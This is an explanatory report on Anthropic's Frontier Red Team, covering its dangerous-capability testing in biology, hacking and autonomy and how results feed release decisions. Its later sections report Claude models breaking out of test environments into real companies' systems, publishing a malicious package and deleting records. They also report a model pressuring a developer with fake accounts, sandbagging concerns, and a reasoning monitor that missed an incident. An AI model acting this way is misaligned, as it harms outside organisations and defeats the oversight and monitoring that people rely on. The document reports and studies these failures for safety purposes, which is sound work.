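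Anthropic has published findings that don't support an alarmist view, which is some evidence that the team doesn't simply report what it expects to find. In its March 2025 post on the team's progress, the company said that the experts who probed its newest model for help with biological weapons had reached mixed conclusions. It also published the small laboratory experiment in which Claude gave no measurable help.

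Outside reviewers are a better protection, because they don't have to share the staff's assumptions. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a company report and not this team's work alone, did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. People who work with AI every day can evidently overestimate or underestimate how much it helps them.

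### Contractors and partners

The team is too small to employ a specialist in every kind of weapon, so it uses outside experts. Gryphon Scientific, the firm from the biology pilot, supplied staff who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. According to Casagrande, the firm also ran controlled experiments for AI developers and advised them on biosecurity policy.

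Other partners include the evaluation companies Pattern Labs and Andon Labs. Pattern Labs worked with the team on cybersecurity tests of Claude 4. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment with Andon Labs in which Claude ran a small shop in the San Francisco office. Government agencies are also partners, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which ran the classified nuclear tests. Anthropic's 2026 cyber advertisement mentions work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

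Outside partners can introduce mistakes of their own. All four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems happened in tests built by a single partner. To work out afterwards how often this had happened, Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, far more than its staff could read. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August 2026, while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

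It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including all of the Frontier Red Team's, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases as serious as the first four.

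## How does it test a model for dangerous abilities?

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* watched the Frontier Red Team test a new model, most likely the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released that month. The team gave the model thousands of questions and tasks in biology, hacking and autonomous work, then compared the results with the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has since replaced many of the tests but still runs each round in much the same way.

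### From new model to verdict

Anthropic starts testing a model before it is finished. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model on September 1, it tests several snapshots, or copies saved at different stages of training. It bases its final judgement on the version it intends to release and on the trend in the earlier ones. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

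Some tests use a "helpful-only" snapshot, a copy without the safeguards that make Claude refuse harmful requests. In the biology tests of Mythos 5.1, even this copy occasionally refused a task or did it badly. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions much.

In an automated test, a program gives the model a task and some resources, then scores the result. For one biology task, the model gets a graphics processor, standard scientific software and two hours. Such tests are easy to repeat, so Anthropic had each model attempt that task eight times. Tests with people take far more effort, and the company may skip uplift trials for a model that isn't more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic runs most of the tests itself, but it also gives copies of the model to outside evaluators and considers their findings. A system card covers the whole company's testing, so the Frontier Red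 Team did not necessarily run every 2026 test described below.

The last step is to compare the results with the thresholds, which takes judgement. Anthropic sets a score it considers "notable" for each automated biology test, but a notable score doesn't mean the model has crossed a threshold. Staff weigh all the scores alongside what the experts reported.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a newsletter review of the next model's system card, Mowshowitz called such judgements "a function of vibes", though he thought they usually led to good decisions. He wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the next biology threshold. That is a reasonable question, because if each model is only slightly better than the last and there is no stated number, the company can always find that the latest one falls a little short.

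### Biology

Claude scored higher than leading experts in virology in March 2025, but Anthropic reported more uneven results on questions about ordinary laboratory research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model at the time, beat human experts at planning DNA cloning and came close to them on understanding protocols and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. It was worse than the experts at interpreting scientific figures. Such a weakness can matter more than the average score, because failure at one step can make a long project fail.

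Knowledge tests can't measure uplift, and the 2023 pilot had no control group. In the small planning trial that Anthropic reported in March 2025, the groups with a recent Claude model "seemed to outperform" those with only the internet, but the trial's design makes the result hard to interpret.

Anthropic didn't say how many people took part, so readers can't tell how easily chance could have produced the difference. The participants also didn't all use the same models. Those from a company called Sepal AI had two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them helpful-only, while Anthropic employees had either another preview version or the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In separate tests, some experts found that the model showed more knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation, while others thought its plans contained too many critical failures to succeed. Anthropic concluded that its models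 couldn't reliably guide a novice through key practical steps, and the evidence couldn't support a much stronger claim.

By September 2026 Claude was passing most of the marks that Anthropic had set. The table gives results for Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic.

| Test | Score that counts as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks about acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
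| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that passes gene-synthesis companies' screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five for one pathogen |
| Predicting how RNA sequences perform | 75th percentile of human participants | Above the 90th percentile |
| Designing new RNA sequences | 75th percentile of human participants | Above the 75th percentile |
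| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Better |

The human participants in the RNA tests were 57 people the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had assessed since 2018. Anthropic describes them as the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 beat the best of them in one of its eight attempts at the prediction task. The virus in the last test is harmless, and gene therapists use its shell to deliver DNA. Anthropic calls both the RNA and virus-shell tests early indicators, because someone designing a new pathogen would need the skills they test and many others.

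Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test. Its automatic grading can pass designs that wouldn't work in a cell and reject some that would.

The experts' reports were less impressive than the scores. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and weapons defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated Mythos 5.1 no higher. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

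Reviewers found scale errors of up to tenfold and figures that the model had guessed. The model also assured users that real obstacles weren't a problem, then readily revised its plan when someone objected. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the mistakes, while others carried them forward. This limits the model's value to a novice, though a group with one competent biologist would have less trouble.

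Anthropic also ran an exercise on a harmless version of the same problem. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which team wrote which plan, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

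This suggests that Claude can make up for much of a biologist's missing expertise in a neighbouring field. It doesn't measure how much Claude adds beyond what the internet offers, because every team had the model. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it, but that is only their estimate.

The results were somewhat stronger for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes the graders' estimate that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

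Anthropic compares all this with two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help a science graduate with a known type of weapon. Anthropic has treated its recent models as having that ability because it can't confidently rule it out. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely produces new ideas and has poor strategic judgement. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, but called it "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

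### Hacking

The cyber results from March 2025 began with capture-the-flag exercises. On Intercode, a public set written for high school competitions, Claude went from solving less than a quarter of the problems to nearly all of them in under a year. On the harder Cybench, it went from about 5 percent to about a third in a year. Cybench has 40 problems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so Claude went from solving roughly two to 13. It had five attempts at each problem, which is a fair way to measure danger because an attacker can usually try again too.

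Anthropic summed this up as progress from a high school student's level to an undergraduate's. Claude still lagged behind human experts. For example, it struggled to find flaws in finished programs without seeing their source code.

A capture-the-flag exercise usually tests one weakness in one system. Someone attacking a company also has to work out which machines exist, break into one and move from there to others. With experts from Carnegie Mellon University, the team tested whether models could do this on simulated networks of about 50 machines. No model succeeded alone. The researchers then supplied Incalmo, a toolkit that one of Anthropic's researchers had developed with academic partners. By giving it simple instructions, Claude and other companies' models could carry out an attack resembling a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

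The danger therefore wasn't specific to Claude, and depended partly on software that people outside AI companies could write. Anthropic expected models with better reasoning to need less help from the toolkit.

Accounts differ on when this testing began. In its July 2026 post on the incidents, Anthropic dated its first cyber evaluations to February 2025, when it ran Cybench on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the *Journal* saw cyber tests in October 2024, and Anthropic's March 2025 post covered a year of work on four models. The February 2025 date may refer only to the current series of tests.

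In July 2025 the team summarised on its blog the tests it had run with Pattern Labs, reporting that Claude Opus 4 did notably better than earlier models. By 2026 the company was also testing whether models could find previously unknown flaws in software. These tests directly measure a skill an attacker would want, whereas in a capture-the-flag exercise someone has planted the weakness.

In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview, on skills such as exploit development (turning a flaw into a working attack). In September it described Mythos 5.1 as the strongest cyber model it had released. Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the internal tests and did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of those in the system card. The Responsible Scaling Policy no longer mentions cyber operations, so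 it has no cyber threshold to compare these results with.

### Autonomy

In 2024 the team measured a model's autonomy by whether it could do the work of a junior research engineer. If it could, a company could run thousands of copies and speed up its own AI research. Dangerous abilities might then emerge faster than anyone could test for them. The comparison is also practical because Anthropic employs such engineers and knows what they do. But the job includes deciding what to try next and noticing when a result looks wrong, and automatically scored tests capture little of either.

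Those tests have largely stopped being useful because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them, and Anthropic didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. Under the current, much more demanding comparison, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress in the field. Anthropic counts a sustained doubling of the pace, caused by AI, as dramatic acceleration.

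The most important evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace staff is their experience of working with it before release. They concluded that it wasn't close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. That may well be right, but they are judging a model that might take their jobs, and many of them also want it to be ready for release.

To check whether AI progress is accelerating, Anthropic uses an index that combines results from many capability tests. Mythos 5.1 scored about 162, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 158 to 169. This was above the long-term trend but roughly in line with the steeper one that began with Mythos Preview. Anthropic interpreted this as no further acceleration, which is correct if the comparison starts at Mythos Preview. Compared with the earlier trend, progress had already sped up. The company redacted many of its other measures from the public version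 of its August risk report.

METR's outside tests of Mythos 5.1 supported Anthropic's assessment. But Mowshowitz reports that in November METR estimated AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He therefore rejected the Mythos 5.2 system card's conclusion that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, since such an uncertain estimate can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. In a securities filing on November 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

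### What weakens the tests

Many of the results depend on very few people. Anthropic describes three chemistry experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. The third may have asked poor questions, or the other two may have been easily impressed. Three ratings are too few to tell, and averaging them would hide the disagreement.

Small changes in the test software can also reverse the ranking of two models. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Both scores are still far above the experts' average, so the test can support a claim that Claude knows more than most virologists about these problems, but it can't reliably rank recent models.

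The team wrote its own additional exercises to check that Claude's improvement in hacking didn't come from leaked answers. The sequences in the 2026 tests with Dyno had never been published, so Anthropic was highly confident that the model couldn't have memorised them.

Some tests become too easy to be informative. In one simulation of an online influence campaign, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the score, but the company still does not know how well the model can manipulate real people.

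A low score may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full abilities. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 more time and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts at the RNA task, the model did better on every measure. The company admits that getting the most scientific help out of a model is still difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers.

This is a particular problem for the verdict on CB-2, which depends on the model's weaknesses. Better prompts and tools partly corrected those weaknesses, but Anthropic found that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort. Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only version used in the expert tests has worse judgement than the released model. If so, the tests may have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do.

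A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, it could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Researchers often read that reasoning to find out whether a model has noticed a test, so this check is becoming less dependable.

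In a separate cyber test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

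Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has objected that there is no safe and effective way to test for these dangers. The team's March 2025 post comes closest to answering this objection. In it, Anthropic said that its ability to run evaluations and detect risks was advancing rapidly, and that it planned to test more often and automate more of the work.

This doesn't really answer Russell, since a method can improve quickly and still be inadequate, as the autonomy tests were once the models outgrew them. A better defence is that a company can still use an imperfect test to decide when to be careful. Anthropic's handling of CB-1 fits that defence, because the company acts as though its models have crossed the threshold, though it hasn't proved that they have. Its handling of CB-2 fits less well, because it relies on the tests to show that a model falls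 short of the threshold, and Russell's objection is strongest there.

Russell also doubted that the testing was safe. Until the summer of 2026, that seemed a smaller concern, because the cyber tests were supposed to run in closed systems with invented targets.

### How Claude reached real companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic started searching the records of its own cyber tests. That same day, it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber evaluations. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. It disclosed them publicly on July 30, after contacting the affected organisations. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

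Claude broke into a real organisation's systems in six of the runs that Anthropic had searched, or about one in 23,500. The fourth incident, which the company found later, brings the total to seven runs. Anthropic runs these tests many thousands of times, so even a failure this rare will probably happen eventually.

All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. None of them specified which systems were off limits. Fortune (2026) attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledged that either could have caught it by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's July disclosure didn't mention the Frontier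 Red Team.

In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

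In another exercise, an imaginary company had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the imaginary target and attacked the real one instead. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised at some point in its reasoning that the company was real, and continued anyway.

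In the third incident from July, an internal research model couldn't find its intended target, then scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less, but its preliminary view is that it was no more severe than the others.

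### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic argued that Claude had received false information about its surroundings and had done what the exercise asked. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped without prompting.

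By September the company had changed its mind. Its researchers had edited the evidence available to the models and restarted them from various points in the transcripts. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking at about the same rate, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual computer outputs from the incident, without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

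Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop was only weakly encouraging, because the model continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. It conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. In its August risk report, the company had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It kept the estimate at "low" in the September system card.

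The revised explanation is more convincing because it comes from experiments as well as from the models' own statements. But Anthropic was investigating its own models and tests. Irregular, which collaborated on the July review and was also conducting an investigation, has an obvious interest in the outcome too.

METR is the most independent of the investigators. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents.

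### What changed in the tests

Anthropic had strengthened its internal security since April, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), it admitted that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The company had relied largely on each test environment's configuration to contain Claude, and it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

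Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber tests and also paused outside tests of unreleased models. Before restarting the internal tests, it built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated systems. A search of recent tests found other configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

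Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to certain practices. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, and report any escape route it finds. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably stop a model that goes outside its permitted targets.

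Two of the new rules address how the exercises went wrong. Testers must confirm that an exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target often looks elsewhere. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as descriptions of the environment. An instruction still applies when someone has left a connection open, whereas a false description leaves the model with no rule to follow, and it may treat the error as part of the game.

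Anthropic then tested whether its monitoring would have caught the original incidents. The new live blocking reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. That is a serious weakness, since this incident worried the company most.

Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include an exercise with no permitted solution. In a reconstruction of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic is unsure how concerned to be about the 30 percent.

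## What do its findings decide inside Anthropic?

The Frontier Red Team can advise Anthropic to hold back a model, but it cannot stop a release. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, that decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The team influences the decision through the evidence it gives them and through what the policy requires them to do when that evidence is inconclusive.

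### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, released with the model in February 2025, describes how the company decides which AI Safety Level a model needs. The Frontier Red Team tests the model and summarises its findings in a Capability Report. The Alignment Stress Testing team then writes an independent critique of the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive read both documents and decide the level.

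Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the report had to include an argument that the model was far enough below each capability threshold, and a recommendation about its release. If Anthropic couldn't make that argument, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would then apply ASL-3 protections and check that the model didn't need anything stronger.

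This rule gave the testers more influence than their formal position suggests, because they didn't have to prove that a model was dangerous. If they refused to write that it was safely below a threshold, the chief executive and the RSO could still overrule them, but the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would receive the report and any internal criticism before the release. The board had to approve changes to the policy, but not the release.

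The rule dates from October 2024. Before that, the policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic dropped them because its best tests changed too often for the board to keep approving new ones, and because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict. Those are good reasons, but a score agreed beforehand is harder to argue with than a written case, and the change gave decision-makers more discretion.

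Anthropic loosened other rules at the same time, after a review of its first year found some lapses. It admitted that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged that none of the lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe. Anthropic also doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

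If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the 2025 policy allowed temporary substitutes, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for some subjects. If those weren't enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security measures were in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

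Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets staff anonymously report suspected violations of the policy and choose who receives the report. A complaint about the RSO can go to a board member. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. These protections would help a tester whose results were suppressed more than one who disagreed with the RSO about what a result meant, because the RSO also interprets the policy.

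### Ten days in February 2025

In February 2025, five members of the team received results from a controlled trial indicating that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then unreleased, could help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the data for hours but still couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held up its release for ten days.

*TIME* told this story in March 2026, and Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, retold it. Logan Graham, the team's leader, recalled the episode for the magazine, so the story rests at least partly on an insider's memory a year later. The system card's account of the decision doesn't mention a delay, but it does mention that the first results showed "complex patterns" and that the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Stress Testing team went through several extra rounds of argument, which fits the story.

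The card also gives the scores from the planning trials with Sepal AI's participants and Anthropic employees. At least one of these trials presumably caused the alarm. Participants had 12 hours over two days, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. In the Sepal group, those with only the internet averaged 24 percent and those with Claude averaged 50 percent. Among Anthropic employees, the averages were 27 and 57 percent, and one employee with Claude scored 91 percent.

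Anthropic had set its thresholds in advance. An average score of 80 percent among people using the model would indicate that the model needed ASL-3, while an average below 50 percent would suggest that people were getting several key steps wrong. The company also looked at the ratio between the groups' scores. Its analysis of real-world attacks suggested that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk and that anything up to 2.8-fold was acceptable. The ratio in the trials was about 2.1.

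That was under the limit, but not by a comfortable margin. Anthropic reported the internet-only score for the Sepal group as 24 percent, plus or minus 9 points. If the true average had been 17, the ratio would have been 2.9. The ratio's meaning is also doubtful, since doubling someone's score on a written plan needn't double their chance of success. Anthropic said it had used a similar limit anyway to be cautious.

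Another test, a long series of virology tasks, was also inconclusive. The model scored 69.7 percent, and Anthropic had decided that a score below 50 percent would rule out the need for ASL-3 and one above 80 percent would establish it.

The strongest argument for release was that nobody in the trials, with or without Claude, produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. Anthropic concluded that the model was far enough from the threshold and released it under ASL-2. Anthropic hadn't repeated the trials on the final version, but checked that its automated scores were in line with those of the versions used in the trials.

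The episode is good evidence that the team's doubts can delay a product, at least briefly, but weaker evidence that they can change what the company finally does, since 3.7 Sonnet came out with the usual level of protection. The story doesn't identify who ordered the delay. The doubts had a more lasting effect on the next model. Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that this model would need ASL-3, and sped up its work on classifiers and monitoring.

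### Why Claude Opus 4 got stronger protections

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected the first version to need a lot of fixing. So the tests of 3.7 Sonnet had largely settled which protections Opus 4 would get before that model was finished.

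The tests of Opus 4 made it hard to argue for a standard below ASL-3. The model was clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet at some of the tasks used as proxies for weapons work, including those about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved in a fundamentally different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, at the same time under ASL-2.

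Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it hadn't found that the model had done so. It was still evaluating the model and said it might return to the baseline protections if they turned out to be enough. It did rule out the need for the next level up, ASL-4.

Even the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, missed this distinction. In July 2025 it described a model as one that Anthropic had "classified as requiring" ASL-3, when it was still undecided whether the model needed it (Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025)).

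Anthropic couldn't be sure partly because its trials were small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) records 8 to 10 participants per group in the Opus 4 trial. In a group of ten, one person who scores 40 points more than expected raises the average by four points. But the Institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

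After deciding to apply ASL-3, Anthropic also had to judge whether its protections were good enough. The policy required them to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that this requirement can reasonably be read in several ways. Anthropic read it as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm. It rejected a reading that would have required complete protection or covered every unlikely route, because it thought the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit.

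Nobody could have met a standard of complete protection, so Anthropic had to read the standard as requiring something less. But Anthropic also wrote the standard and decided that it had passed.

On May 14, 2025, about a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard to exclude the theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. It argued that the danger it had in mind would come from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic was about to have to meet the standard.

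Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped another commitment, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels. As a result, it released its first ASL-3 model without having specified the ASL-4 protections.

### What changed in February 2026

The 2025 policy was already becoming hard to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder, and called the assessment "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

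Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old rules. Under those rules, the company had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did. In the new version, the company made fewer promises for itself and turned the rest into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic argues that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*.

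A footnote in the 2025 policy also weakened the old promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its required protections if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest about such limits than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow in practice. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. That worry is hard to dismiss, because every developer can point to a less careful rival. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment in anticipation of having to choose between pausing and falling behind, before any test result had forced that choice.

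The Next Web summed up the new policy as a promise only to match competitors' safety efforts. That is too harsh, because some of the commitments don't depend on competitors.

### What a test result can still trigger

Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, links these findings to these steps.

| What Anthropic finds | What it has committed to do |
|---|---|
| A model can significantly help a science graduate make a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
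| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst threats |
| A newly released model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public | Publish an analysis of that model's risks |
| A model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed | Publish an analysis within 30 days |
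| A model crosses the threshold for automating AI research | Get an outside review if the public risk report leaves out important information, and in two situations delay development or release |

The last row covers two narrow situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can already make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

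The policy requires no delay when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and an April 2026 update clarified that it remains free to pause, as any company is.

Test results can also lead to decisions that the policy doesn't require. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 50 vetted partners after it found thousands of unknown software flaws in tests. The policy had no threshold for hacking, and the 2025 version listed cyber operations only as an ability to keep studying. The company's leaders could therefore have released the model more widely without breaking the policy.

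### Who writes the assessments now

Since February 2026, Anthropic's main assessment has been the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. It tested the idea in summer 2025 with a report on sabotage. Anthropic gave an internal stress-testing team and METR the passages it withheld from the public and asked them whether withholding was justified (Anthropic, 2025).

Under the current policy, "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and write the report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the chief executive and the RSO make the final decision. The policy doesn't name the Frontier Red Team. In early 2025 the system card showed that the team had written the Capability Report, but the rules no longer show how much of the assessment the team does.

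Under the old procedure, the board and the trust received the Capability Report before a release. They now receive each Risk Report promptly after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, and not every new model gets one.

But the board and the trust have also gained a veto in one important case. Both must explicitly approve the report if a major part of Anthropic's justification for going ahead is that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. This check is useful because a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use that excuse.

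The second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) highlights a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that the public had not heard of. Anthropic has no plans to release it. The new procedure handles this case better than one tied to product launches, because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months without selling it.

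The company rated four kinds of risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the blog rud.is, points out that two of the ratings had worsened since February, though neither was above "low". One was for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and the other was for known types of chemical and biological weapons, the danger that led to the Opus 4 decision.

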